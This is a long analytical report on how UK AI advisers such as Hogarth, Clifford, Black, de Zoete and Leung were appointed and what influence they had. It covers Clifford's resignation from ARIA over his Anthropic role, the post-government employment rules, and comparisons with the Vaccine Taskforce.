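Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on Friday 4 September in a letter published by the House of Commons. She called the plan "a clear conflict of interest" for the chair of a body that puts public money into AI research. She asked what assessment officials had made, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government could imagine any conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

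On Monday 7 September, five days after the news of his appointment, Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA so that his new role would not become "a distraction" from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said that no one had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since he may have expected criticism and left before anyone asked him to.

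Byrne wrote to the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, that Monday after the announcement, so his letter cannot have caused it. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what safeguards the two sides had agreed, whether the government would publish its assessment, and whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly.

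The dispute was about whether the government should have approved the arrangement. Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and The Next Web found no evidence that he had.

According to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), Clifford agreed to Reynolds's request to stay as chair until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor. He therefore held the Aria and Anthropic roles together for about two months, even though he had resigned over that combination.

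Byrne had asked for a reply by 11 September and Onwurah by 18 September. Neither minister's reply on Clifford seems to have been published by early December. The government does not seem to have named a new chair of ARIA. The assessment that Onwurah and Byrne both asked about is still not public.

#### Was recusal enough?

The department would presumably argue that ARIA's chair has limited power. Executives choose the suppliers and manage the programmes, and ARIA neither regulates Anthropic nor tests its models. If the chair also leaves the room whenever Anthropic comes up, he has few chances to favour it.

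Tom Darling, who runs The New Contract, a group that campaigns on AI and work, challenged that defence in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He pointed out that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about young British companies, and that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. A recusal from "Anthropic-related business" would not cover a presentation about a small biotechnology company that Anthropic had not yet thought of buying. Clifford would still know what he had learned even if he kept it to himself, and Anthropic's rivals might reasonably hesitate to tell ARIA their plans.

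The contrast with 2023 is also awkward for the department. DSIT considered Hogarth's shares in Anthropic such a serious conflict that he had to sell them at an old price. Three years later, another department allowed a full-time Anthropic executive to chair a public body. Hogarth's conflict was more direct because his job involved testing Anthropic's models, but a salary and a duty of loyalty to an employer tie a person to a company at least as closely as a minority shareholding does.

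### The rules on taking a job after government

Clifford was the third person involved in these events to join Anthropic, after Rishi Sunak and Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith. Different rules applied to each because Sunak had been a minister, Booth-Smith a special adviser and Clifford a direct appointee.

| Last government post | Rules on new jobs | How long they last | Who considers the job |
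|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Business Appointment Rules for Former Ministers | Two years | An advisory committee, ACOBA, until October 2025; since then the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards |
| Special adviser or civil servant | Business Appointment Rules for civil servants | Up to two years, depending on seniority | The department; for the most senior, ACOBA and since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission |
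| Direct ministerial appointee | Conditions in the letter of appointment; unclear whether the Business Appointment Rules also apply | Ten weeks in Clifford's case, for certain investment work only | The department |

#### Sunak

Sunak applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) about becoming a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA published its decision in October 2025, shortly before the government abolished the committee. He told the committee that he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. He would advise the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends and have no contact with the British government.

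ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) considers two risks, that the job was a reward for something he had done in office and that he would give Anthropic unfair access. The committee dismissed the first. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular. He had met the company once, with others, at a discussion in May 2023, and the government's agreements with it dated from after he left. The committee took the second risk more seriously because countries were still arguing about how to regulate AI. It set these conditions, most of them for two years from his last day as a minister:

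- He must not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help the company, or start any contact with the government on its behalf.
- He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts connected with the government's work.
- He must limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister.
- He must never use privileged information from his time in office. This condition has no end date.

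The two years ended in July 2026. Sunak must still follow Parliament's own ban on paid lobbying while he is an MP.

These conditions are clear and public, unlike Hogarth's in 2023, but enforcement was weak. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers had to follow ACOBA's advice, but the committee had no power to punish a former minister who ignored it. No rule on lobbying can stop a former Prime Minister from explaining to a company, in private and in general terms, how British governments make decisions.

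#### Booth-Smith

Booth-Smith was a special adviser, so the civil servants' version of the rules applied to him after he left No 10 with Sunak in July 2024. It is unclear when he joined Anthropic or what conditions he had to accept.

Anthropic had promised ACOBA that other senior staff, such as its policy team, would deal with the British government instead of Sunak. If Booth-Smith, who ran Sunak's office, is one of those staff, the company keeps much of the access that the committee wanted to prevent, unless he had similar restrictions.

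#### Clifford and other direct appointees

The rules for direct appointees are the least clear. Munby told Stowell in 2023 that the "standard business appointment rules" would apply to everyone in the Taskforce when their terms ended, which ought to have included Hogarth and his board. But the conditions DSIT published for Clifford's post as adviser do not mention those rules. They kept him away from Entrepreneur First's investment decisions for ten weeks, until early October 2025, and required him to discuss any confidential knowledge with the Permanent Secretary when he left. The ten-week limit would not have stopped him from joining an AI company the day after he stopped advising Starmer, though he waited 13 months to do so.

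If the ordinary two-year rules had applied to that post, they would have run until July 2027 and covered Clifford's move to Anthropic. No published advice suggests that anyone considered the Anthropic job under those rules. The only thing the department is known to have reviewed is the overlap with ARIA. If Clifford had left ARIA a month earlier, the government might not have had to review the job, even though he would have known just as much about its AI plans.

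DSIT still listed him as a member of AISI's advisory board in February 2025, and it is unclear when he left. AISI tests Anthropic's models, so that post would have been a more direct conflict than his ARIA role if he had still held it in September 2026.

Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told The Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government may weaken the state's position if it later wants to argue for caution. Darling proposed a legally required cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to working for companies it affects. Byrne went less far, asking Reynolds whether the government would review its rules for sectors such as AI.

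Few investors would accept a part-time, unpaid post like Clifford's if it barred them from their own industry for two years afterwards, and those who did might be retired or already rich. But the Business Appointment Rules can let people take jobs in a related industry, with conditions. Sunak took the Anthropic job 14 months after leaving office, with published limits on what he could do there. The government could write the same procedure into the appointment letters of its direct appointees, which is roughly what Munby told Stowell it had already done.

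## How did these people come to be appointed?

There is no sign that the government advertised any of the AI posts the five held between 2023 and 2025. It did not have to advertise the direct ministerial appointments, because ministers can fill those without a competition. Hogarth has said that somebody asked him to take the job, but has not said who. It is unclear who first approached the other four.

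The table adds Clifford's earlier job at ARIA and the two posts de Zoete took in 2026.

| Post | Advertised? | What had made the person known |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth: chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | No sign of it | His writing and investments in AI |
| Clifford: chair of ARIA, 2022 | Yes | His investment firm and his writing on research funding |
| Clifford: Taskforce and summit, 2023 | No sign of it | Chairing ARIA |
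| Clifford: Action Plan and adviser, 2024 to 2025 | No sign of it | The summit |
| Black: summit representative, 2023 | No sign of it | Work as G7 and G20 sherpa |
| De Zoete: Sunak's AI adviser, 2023 | No sign of it | His seat on the Cabinet Office board |
| De Zoete: DSIT adviser, March 2026 | DSIT did not say | His work for Sunak |
| Leung: Prime Minister's AI adviser, 2025 | No sign of it | Her job at AISI |
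| De Zoete: director of AISI, August 2026 | Not public | His work for Sunak and DSIT |

The dates also make open competitions unlikely for the Action Plan role and the adviser post that Leung took. Applications to chair ARIA closed on 16 March 2022, according to Saxton Bampfylde's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) Chair*, and Clifford took up that post in July. By contrast, he started work on the Action Plan 18 days after the 2024 general election, and Leung became Starmer's adviser within about two months of Clifford confirming that he would leave.

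Sunak was also in a hurry. In "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons* hosted by Brad Smith of Microsoft, he recalled wanting to hold a summit within six months, which made some officials nervous.

### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth studied AI at Cambridge before he co-founded Songkick, Verdict reported. He does not seem to have worked in government before 2023, but he had written publicly about AI. The annual *State of AI* report, which he wrote with Nathan Benaich, covered safety and politics as well as research and industry, according to UKTN (2023). His *Financial Times* essay came out in April 2023, the month the government announced the Taskforce, and he was chair of the Taskforce by the middle of June.

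The essay may have got Hogarth the job, but the order of events does not prove it. Clifford, who was helping to design the Taskforce that spring, could also have suggested him. DSIT's later register shows that Clifford had money in what appears to be a fund run by Hogarth's firm, but it does not include the date he invested. There is no evidence that Clifford recommended Hogarth.

Hogarth described the offer to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said he had found it daunting when somebody asked him, because he would have to do the work on top of his day job. He also recalled being told, "You report to me and the Secretary of State". The "me" must be Sunak, so the Prime Minister probably gave him the mandate in person, even if an official or adviser had made the first approach.

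He told the peers there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares. Few people could have afforded to accept those terms.

### Matt Clifford

Clifford went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Kennedy Scholarship, which pays for British graduates to study there or at Harvard. He said in the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* that his time at MIT convinced him technology would be the main factor in his career, and that he enjoyed being close to both its uses and the policy around it. He then worked for the consultancy McKinsey but felt too far from the real action, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* He founded Entrepreneur First in 2011.

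The firm brought Clifford contacts as well as money. His website lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the firm's backers. Hassabis already had a stake in Clifford's business when Sunak's government wanted to negotiate with DeepMind and the other leading AI companies.

He told ChinaTalk that he also published a newsletter, *Thoughts in Between*, for four years, and that much of it was about AI, China and public funding for research. Before ARIA existed, he had written about what he hoped it would become. He gave up the newsletter when he became ARIA's chair.

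Boris Johnson's government announced that appointment in *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. Of Clifford's government roles, it is the only one the government is known to have advertised. Recruitment firms often invite people to apply, so it is unclear whether he applied on his own initiative.

His post at ARIA made him a public figure in government science a year before ministers needed help with AI. In June 2023, The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) introduced him by mentioning both his work on the Taskforce and his ARIA post. It is not publicly known who brought him into the Taskforce that spring.

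Each of his later jobs made him a stronger candidate for the next. The summit had shown Labour ministers that he could work with companies and foreign governments, and he had no party role that would have made it awkward for them to appoint him. In the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026) he called himself a "non political appointee" under both prime ministers. Sunak told Smith he was pleased that the new government had kept some of his team.

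The rules of June 2024 required officials to justify a direct appointment in writing, so there should be a record of why ministers chose Clifford for the Action Plan without a competition. The government does not seem to have published it.

Clifford, like Hogarth, could afford to work unpaid. He told the BBC that his business had done far better than he expected, which left him free to do public service in his late thirties.

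### Jonathan Black

Black's route was the most conventional. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black*, he was private secretary to the Labour Chancellors Gordon Brown and Alistair Darling from 2005 to 2007 and press secretary to their Conservative successor, George Osborne, from 2011 to 2014. From 2017 he was one of Britain's main Brexit negotiators, and in 2019 he became sherpa and a deputy national security adviser.

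Black was still sherpa when Britain chaired the G7 in 2021. Sunak was Chancellor then, so he very probably knew Black's work. Few other people had recently prepared a summit for a British prime minister, and Black was already a civil servant, though on leave. Sunak's office could have telephoned him, but no public account describes how it approached him.

Black was also the only one of the five with a senior government career to go back to. After his fellowship, he returned to government as a deputy national security adviser. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Jonathan Black*, he remained in government until 2025 and then became a visiting fellow at the center, which is part of Columbia University.

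### Henry de Zoete

De Zoete had been in and out of government since 2010, first as Michael Gove's special adviser. After Vote Leave he went into business, and his energy-switching company raised £120,000 for a 3 per cent stake on the television programme *Dragons' Den*, Trendall reported.

De Zoete joined the board of the Cabinet Office in 2020, when his former colleague Dominic Cummings was the Prime Minister's chief adviser. It is unclear whether Cummings was involved in the appointment. De Zoete also spent three years on the advisory board of the Government Digital Service, according to the Oxford Martin School. He was still on the Cabinet Office board in 2023, when Sunak and Oliver Dowden, who ran the department, wanted an AI adviser.

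His UK government biography lists no AI post before that date. Some of the start-ups he backed may have used AI, but Sunak and Dowden probably valued him more for knowing how departments work and how founders think than for any AI experience.

Officials normally have to fill civil service posts like his by open competition, so it is less obvious why they could choose him without advertising. They may have used one of the exceptions to this rule.

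#### De Zoete's return in 2026

De Zoete continued to work for the government after losing his job when Sunak left office. In 2024 and 2025 he served on a Department of Health working group on data and technology for Labour's 10 Year Health Plan. He also sat on the board of Oak National Academy, a public body that produces teaching materials.

In March 2026 DSIT hired him as a part-time adviser on investment and AI. Trendall asked the department about the job's hours, salary and grade, whether it had advertised the job, and whether it had considered anyone else. DSIT replied only that the appointment had complied with the recruitment rules.

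DSIT might have held an open competition that de Zoete won, or it might have used an exception and spoken to nobody else. Both can be lawful, but in the second case no outsider would have had a chance. An exception would have been easy to justify because he had done similar work before. Some people minded how he got the job, but Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, welcomed the appointment and said the government needed more people like de Zoete.

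Five months later de Zoete became director of AISI, replacing an interim director. The announcement that UKTN reported did not explain the selection. If the post is graded at director level or above, the Civil Service Commission would have had to approve any exception to open competition.

De Zoete had helped to found the institute, so he would have been a strong candidate in any competition. But he had just spent five months in the department that ran it. If DSIT did not open that first job to others, he had an advantage in competing for the second, because they had no chance to get the same experience.

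### Jade Leung

Leung has a doctorate in AI governance, the study of how society should control the technology. She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and led its research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Her publications include papers on regulating frontier AI and on testing models for extreme risks, topics that closely match AISI's work.

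Jade Leung joined OpenAI in 2021 (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*) and became its governance lead in June 2022 (BusinessCloud). She left for AISI in October 2023, taking a large pay cut. She told Perrigo (2024, *Jade Leung*) that a body representing the public, outside the companies that build AI, should decide how to govern it.

It is unclear who recruited her to AISI, or who proposed her to Starmer two years later. Clifford may have had a say, since he was on AISI's advisory board while she worked there. When the news came out, he called her a "major upgrade on the last AI adviser" on social media, but he may have learned of the choice when everyone else did.

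Unlike Hogarth and Clifford in 2023, Leung already worked full-time for the government when Starmer chose her. He could ask colleagues who saw her every day about her work.

### What did each of them bring?

None of the five was known for building AI models. Leung had worked closest to AI research, but her field was governance. Hogarth had studied AI and followed it closely as an investor. The people who had trained and tested models, such as Geoffrey Irving, took posts inside AISI instead. Sunak and Starmer seem to have wanted advisers who understood the technology well enough to deal with those specialists and with companies.

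Black had the most experience of diplomacy, and he and de Zoete knew Whitehall best. Clifford had some experience of public bodies from ARIA but had to learn how governments make decisions while preparing the summit. Hogarth was the newest to government and relied on Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, for knowledge of how it worked.

Hogarth and Clifford had the closest ties to AI companies, through their investments, and Leung had worked at OpenAI. These ties were part of the reason to hire them, but they also created conflicts of interest that DSIT had to manage. Black had no publicly known ties of this kind.

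### Can anyone learn from five cases?

These careers do not by themselves explain the appointments, because many other people have founded companies, written newsletters or taken modest public posts without hearing from a prime minister. The government has not published a list of the people it considered and rejected, so the public cannot check whether the five differed from them in any important way.

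Qualifications alone do not explain who was appointed. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised the government until the council closed. He told the Lords committee, at the same hearing as Hogarth, that he had also led a group that contributed ideas to the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf. On paper he was at least as qualified as Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. He may not have wanted the job, or ministers may have preferred an investor.

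Luck clearly mattered. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, Sunak would have been out of office and Hogarth might have remained an investor. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had been playing "on easy mode", with new organisations, money and political support, and that he knew people more talented than him who had become deeply disillusioned working in government.

Contacts mattered too, though party loyalty seems to have mattered less. A Labour government hired the former digital director of Vote Leave, and Clifford served both parties. But the appointees still came from a small group. Clifford was vice-chair of the board that Hogarth chaired, Leung worked for the institute that the board advised, and de Zoete had helped to found the institute. One innocent reason is that few people in Britain knew much about frontier AI in 2023, and those who did tended to know each other.

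At the September 2023 hearing, Baroness Harding pointed out that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that he had been in post for only 11 weeks and would announce more members. An unnamed industry source later complained to Democracy for Sale that the government should not have let one investor write its AI policy. An open competition might have produced the same appointments, but ministers would have seen other candidates.

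### How can people without contacts get in?

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, while Hogarth had counted 10 people with real frontier expertise in September 2023. The civil service normally fills jobs like these through open competition, so applicants do not need to know a minister. They do need a strong technical record and must accept lower pay. Hogarth said in 2023 that companies were offering his recruits ten times as much to stay in the private sector.

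Early recruits came by different routes. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job in 2024. He explained his decision in *Why I joined AISI*, partly because people considering a similar move kept asking him about it. Nitarshan Rajkumar had not finished his PhD when he became a policy adviser. When he left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* credited him with helping to create the institute.

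People who are better at policy than programming can join the civil service and move into AI work later. Oliver Jones was private secretary to two prime ministers and worked on the Bletchley summit before becoming a deputy director for international AI policy, according to the OECD's *Oliver Jones*. The Incubator for AI, the government team that builds AI tools, advertised in 2026 for a strategy officer at a fairly junior grade.

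Public boards are another open route, but mainly for people who are already senior. ARIA's *Candidate Brief Non-Executive Directors* lists the interview date, the length of the term and the panel members, which is far more than the public knows about how ministers chose any of the five AI advisers. The panel still included well-known figures, among them Clifford and Kate Bingham, the former chair of the vaccine taskforce.

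## Did the outside advisers change what government did?

Ministers have thanked the AI advisers for a great deal, but an adviser can be busy and well liked without changing what government does. Good evidence of influence would be a decision that would probably have gone another way without the adviser, a result that came sooner than officials could have managed alone, or a new body that continued after its founders left.

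All of this involves some guesswork. Any claim that Ian Hogarth sped things up depends on what officials would have done without him. A body can also last simply because no minister wants the trouble of closing it.

### What does research on tsars show?

In 2012, Ruth Levitt and William Solesbury of King's College London made the first detailed study of British policy tsars. The government kept no central list, so they compiled their own and found more than 260 appointments between May 1997 and July 2012. The rate rose from 3 a year in Tony Blair's first government to 43 a year after 2010, according to a summary from NYU. In *New development* (2013), Levitt and Solesbury describe most of the tsars as businessmen or retired public servants whom departments left free to work as they wished.

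Levitt and Solesbury found that ministers liked tsars because they were cheap, reported directly and usually finished within 6 to 12 months. In *Open policy making* (2013), they credit Adair Turner on pensions and Lord Browne on university funding with real influence, but think Mary Portas on high streets and James Caan on social mobility achieved little. These judgements are the researchers' own, because departments did not evaluate the work afterwards. About a fifth of tsars published no report.

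The verdict on an adviser's work can also change over time. Levitt and Solesbury counted Andrew Dilnot's work on social care among the successes, but in 2024 Labour ministers abandoned the cap on care costs that he had proposed 13 years earlier. Clifford's advice on copyright lasted 14 months. *Tsars must not become tsarist*, an editorial in Civil Service World, warned that tsars depend so much on their patrons that a change of minister can abruptly end their proposals.

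The King's researchers also found that ministers frequently followed their tsars' advice. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because ministers choose people they already know. The two researchers wrote in Prospect's *Who are the tsars* that some ministers want "independent" support for a policy they already favour. Peter Kyle, for example, asked an investor in technology companies how to make the AI industry grow, and he probably already agreed with much of the answer.

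Some tsars protected their independence by keeping ministers at a distance. John Hills, who served on Turner's pensions commission, told Marrs (2013) that he let the government see the commission's reports only once they were printed. Clifford worked much more closely with the department, so the government could act on the plan as soon as it came out, but readers cannot tell whether he dropped any ideas because ministers disliked them.

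In *“Tsars” in their eyes*, the Institute for Government agreed that such informal practice makes impact hard to judge. It opposed heavier regulation, since ministers often appoint a tsar because they need to act quickly. But it wanted ministers to publish their reasons for each appointment and what they did with the advice. Levitt and Solesbury drafted a code that would also have made departments report on the strengths and weaknesses of past appointments. Sir Stephen Boys Smith, who had carried out four such exercises, feared that a code would remove the flexibility that made them work.

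Kakabadse (2026), in *Do outsiders in government really work?*, objects that politicians talk about "bringing in outsiders" as if it were one thing. The AI posts support this objection, since Hogarth had to help build a team, Clifford had to produce a report from his review, and Leung gave private advice. The team would have failed if it had closed within a year, but nobody expected the review to continue after its report.

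### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Ministers said in 2023 and again in 2026 that their AI taskforces would learn from the Vaccine Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, proposed it in spring 2020 as a dedicated team to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines.

About 200 vaccines were in early development. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce put the chance that any one would prove safe and effective at between 5 and 10 per cent. It therefore bought rights to seven, of several types. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent; at 5 per cent each, it was about 30 per cent. The true odds were probably better, because the specialists had already ruled out the weakest candidates.

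Boris Johnson chose Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, to chair the taskforce. She worked full-time and unpaid from 16 May 2020 until December. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) lists the conditions she set: a clear mandate with a direct line to the Prime Minister, quick decisions from within the business department, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and approval of all communications in advance.

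The taskforce had three objectives, though people often remember it as having only one. Johnson asked Bingham to secure vaccines for Britain, to see that other countries got them too, and to prepare for future pandemics. In June she turned these into seven goals to meet by the time she left, each with a page of measurable targets. One goal was to obtain rights to a range of vaccines that could protect the most vulnerable people by the middle of 2021.

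The Treasury agreed a budget of £5.2 billion in July. A panel of four ministers had to approve every vaccine deal and any manufacturing project above £70 million, and officials took the smaller decisions, so Bingham could not spend the money on her own authority. Nick Elliott, the director general, built the civil service side of the team and made sure it followed the law and proper procedures.

Bingham also had less contact with Johnson than her direct line to him suggests. She wrote that she did not have "a great deal of interaction with him", apart from occasional meetings and messages, while she spoke to the Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, most weekends. The direct line was still useful if other departments knew she could use it, and she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had wanted it for the authority it gave her.

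Britain gave the first dose of an approved Covid-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the Covid-19 inquiry, called the development and distribution of vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories (*Module 4 Chair's Statement*). Outsiders could also measure the results. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that England had wasted only 4 per cent of its doses by the end of October 2021.

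It is harder to say how much of this was due to Bingham. The government dates its first deal, for 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, to 17 May 2020, the day after she started, so Vallance and the officials must have done most of the work on it. The other six deals came between July and November, while she was in charge.

The search for Covid-19 drugs can be roughly compared with the vaccine programme. In closing arguments to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one participant said that the vaccine programme had the highest priority, independence and funding, while the drugs programme was slower and more bureaucratic. That would support Bingham's way of working. But the participant was arguing a case, and finding a drug is a different scientific problem from developing a vaccine. Hallett counted the discovery of an effective treatment as a success too.

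### Did the AI posts have the same advantages?

| | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Clifford as adviser, 2025 | 2026 AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Seven goals with measurable targets | Build a team to evaluate frontier AI | Advise on carrying out the Action Plan | Direct AI strategy and spread AI through public services |
| Money | £5.2 billion | £100 million at first | None under his control | Not given at launch |
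| Direct line to the Prime Minister | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the chair |
| Outsider's or chair's time | Full-time | Part-time | One day a week | Not given |

Every AI post in the table had a direct line to the Prime Minister, which is the easiest feature to copy. None had a budget or a set of targets like Bingham's. Hogarth's £100 million was about 2 per cent of what the Vaccine Taskforce received, though he did not have to buy supplies for the whole population.

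The difference in bargaining power mattered more. Bingham's team could offer a company a large order before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. Hogarth had no such order to offer AI companies in return for access to their models. The government could offer its security agencies' knowledge of biological and cyber threats, which was useful to the companies but easier to turn down than billions of pounds. Several companies delayed access for months after promising it.

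It was also harder to tell when Hogarth had succeeded. With vaccines, an independent regulator decided whether each one was safe and effective, and the NHS could count how many people received it. But if AISI finds a flaw in an AI model and the company fixes it before release, the public doesn't see the result.

Bingham accepted tighter limits on investment than Clifford did. Her firm agreed not to invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair, and one of its funds stopped buying and selling vaccine shares until 12 months after she left. Clifford could not take part in his firm's investment decisions for ten weeks.

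*Learnings from the vaccines taskforce* (Carroll, Nguyen Van Tam and colleagues, 2024) credited the Vaccine Taskforce's success to a clear mission, a mixed team, a willingness to take risks and support from the top of government. Three members of the taskforce wrote the paper with other researchers, so they were partly judging their own work, but the paper also warned against "taskforcification", the belief that a taskforce is always the right structure. Carroll and colleagues thought a taskforce suited a new problem with specific goals and a limited time, and they preferred the name "task and finish force".

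According to LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023), ministers had by then adopted the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for work on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction, while dismantling the approach for vaccines.

Hogarth's team fitted Carroll and colleagues' description at first, because it had a summit to prepare for and a new problem to study. But testing AI models has no end date, so turning the team into an institute made sense. The 2026 AI Taskforce fits the description less well, because a government could pursue growth and better public services for decades.

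In *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government proposes a different test for such units. She thinks they are more likely to succeed if they sit at the centre of government under a powerful minister, work on a priority of the Prime Minister's that no single department is responsible for, and start while the policy is still taking shape. She was writing about three other taskforces, which Louise Haigh chairs, but the AI taskforce meets most of these conditions.

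Keenan also found "taskforce fatigue" among officials, who had seen new teams duplicate their work or disregard it. Burnham reduced the risk of duplication by moving DSIT's AI strategy work to the centre of government instead of leaving a rival team in the department. The health department and others still have their own AI plans, and the Taskforce could easily treat those as inputs to its own.

### Short terms and familiar faces

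How long someone held a post is a poor measure of how much work they did. Murray's answer to Parliament gives the agreed hours for some of the AI posts.

| Post | Length | Agreed time |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford, Action Plan review | Six weeks | 4 to 8 days a month |
| Clifford and Black, summit representatives | About three months | Not given |
| Clifford, Prime Minister's AI adviser | Six and a half months | One day a week |
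| Bingham, Vaccine Taskforce (for comparison) | About seven months | Full-time |
| Leung, Prime Minister's AI adviser | Thirteen months | Split with AISI |
| Hogarth, chair of the Taskforce and AISI | Thirty months to December 2025 | Ten days a year in his last term |

On those terms, Clifford had about 6 to 11 working days to review all of AI policy and make 50 recommendations. He very probably worked longer, but officials must still have done much of the research and drafting. Hogarth's last ten months came to about eight days of work.

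A short term does little harm when the job has a natural end. The summit took place and the review produced its report. Bingham set her targets for the month she expected to leave, so her successor knew what she had and had not finished.

Clifford's post as adviser was different, because most of the Action Plan still had to be carried out when he left. Simon Baxter, an analyst at TechMarketView, noted at the time that no successor had been named and asked whether the work would continue at the same pace. In *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role*, Baxter (2025) thought the National Data Library might never start. This was too pessimistic, since the library got its money and Leung arrived two weeks after Clifford left. But Clifford was no longer advising Starmer when ministers dropped the copyright reform he had wanted, and Leung had not written the plan she was helping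 to carry out.

The rules on direct appointments don't explain why these terms were so short. Murray's list shows Sir John Bell serving as a life sciences champion from 2011 to the end of 2025, for 30 days a year. By contrast, DSIT appointed three "AI Ambassadors" in November 2025 for two days a year each. They may be good at publicity, but two days a year is very little time to change a policy.

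Levitt and Solesbury wrote in Prospect that most tsars and the officials who work with them serve only once, and concluded that government had learned nothing systematically from 15 years of appointments. The AI posts had more continuity, because Clifford, de Zoete, Leung and Ollie Ilott each worked on AI in more than one post. Baxter called Clifford a bridge between successive governments.

This continuity partly made up for the advisers' short terms. When Clifford wrote the Action Plan, he already knew which companies had let AISI test their models and how much persuasion that had taken. An adviser new to government would have needed weeks to find out. Bingham made a related point at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, saying that civil servants change posts too often to build up expertise. On AI, a few outsiders and long-serving officials supplied the institutional memory that the department lacked,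 but they also carried their assumptions from one government to the next.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Rishi Sunak's own interest in AI explains much of what happened in 2023. His government committed the money and promised the summit before it chose Hogarth, Clifford and Black. The representatives can therefore take credit for how the summit turned out, but not for the decision to hold it. De Zoete or Clifford may have encouraged Sunak privately before then.

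Starmer and Burnham both kept AISI because by then its researchers, test results and working relationships with AI companies made it more useful to keep than to close, not because of Sunak's enthusiasm. Hogarth helped to create those advantages, although AISI's managers and staff contributed more to the later growth.

Permanent officials also deserve more credit than they get in most announcements. Ilott ran Hogarth's team, Black was himself an official, and DSIT turned Clifford's recommendations into budgets and contracts. Officials could probably have set up a testing body without an outside chair, but they would have found it harder to hire people from leading laboratories within months on public salaries. That recruitment is the strongest argument that Hogarth made a difference, though it rests partly on his own account.

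Kyle asked Clifford, an outsider, to write the Action Plan but left the promised law on the most powerful AI models with his department. The plan came out within six months, while the law had still not appeared by December 2026. This is only a rough comparison between outsiders and officials, because a law needs time in Parliament and can burden powerful companies, whereas many of Clifford's recommendations offered them benefits. Ministers also seem to have wanted growth more than regulation, so the difference in timing is at least as much evidence of their priorities as of the effect of using an outsider.

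Clifford's influence is easiest to see in the parts of the plan that DSIT was not already working towards. DSIT was already building supercomputers before he wrote the plan, but the state's fund for AI companies looks much more like his proposal than like DSIT's first response. Other people may have argued for the fund too.

The rapid progress of AI is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the advisers' work. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments in many countries began to worry about the same models, and the United States announced its own safety institute during the Bletchley summit. Britain would probably have eventually built some capacity to test AI without the advisers, but that progress does not explain why Britain had a team in place so early or why so much of the team was made up of researchers.

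Events may also help explain Burnham's change of tone in November 2026. AISI's directors had just warned him about the speed of AI development, but he was also speaking to MPs after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The AI minister then advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Any prime minister would have been under pressure to respond to the attack. AISI's contribution was more specific, because it could tell him what companies were doing with AI inside their own laboratories.

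Independent researchers have mostly assessed the institutions rather than the people who advised on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's favourable verdict on AISI in 2026, for example, is good evidence that the institute does useful work, but they did not examine whether it had needed an outside chair.

The private advice that de Zoete, Clifford and Leung gave is the hardest to assess. An adviser may do most good by talking a prime minister out of a bad idea, and neither has much reason to make that public. Departments normally send their papers to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may be able to start assessing this advice in the 2040s.
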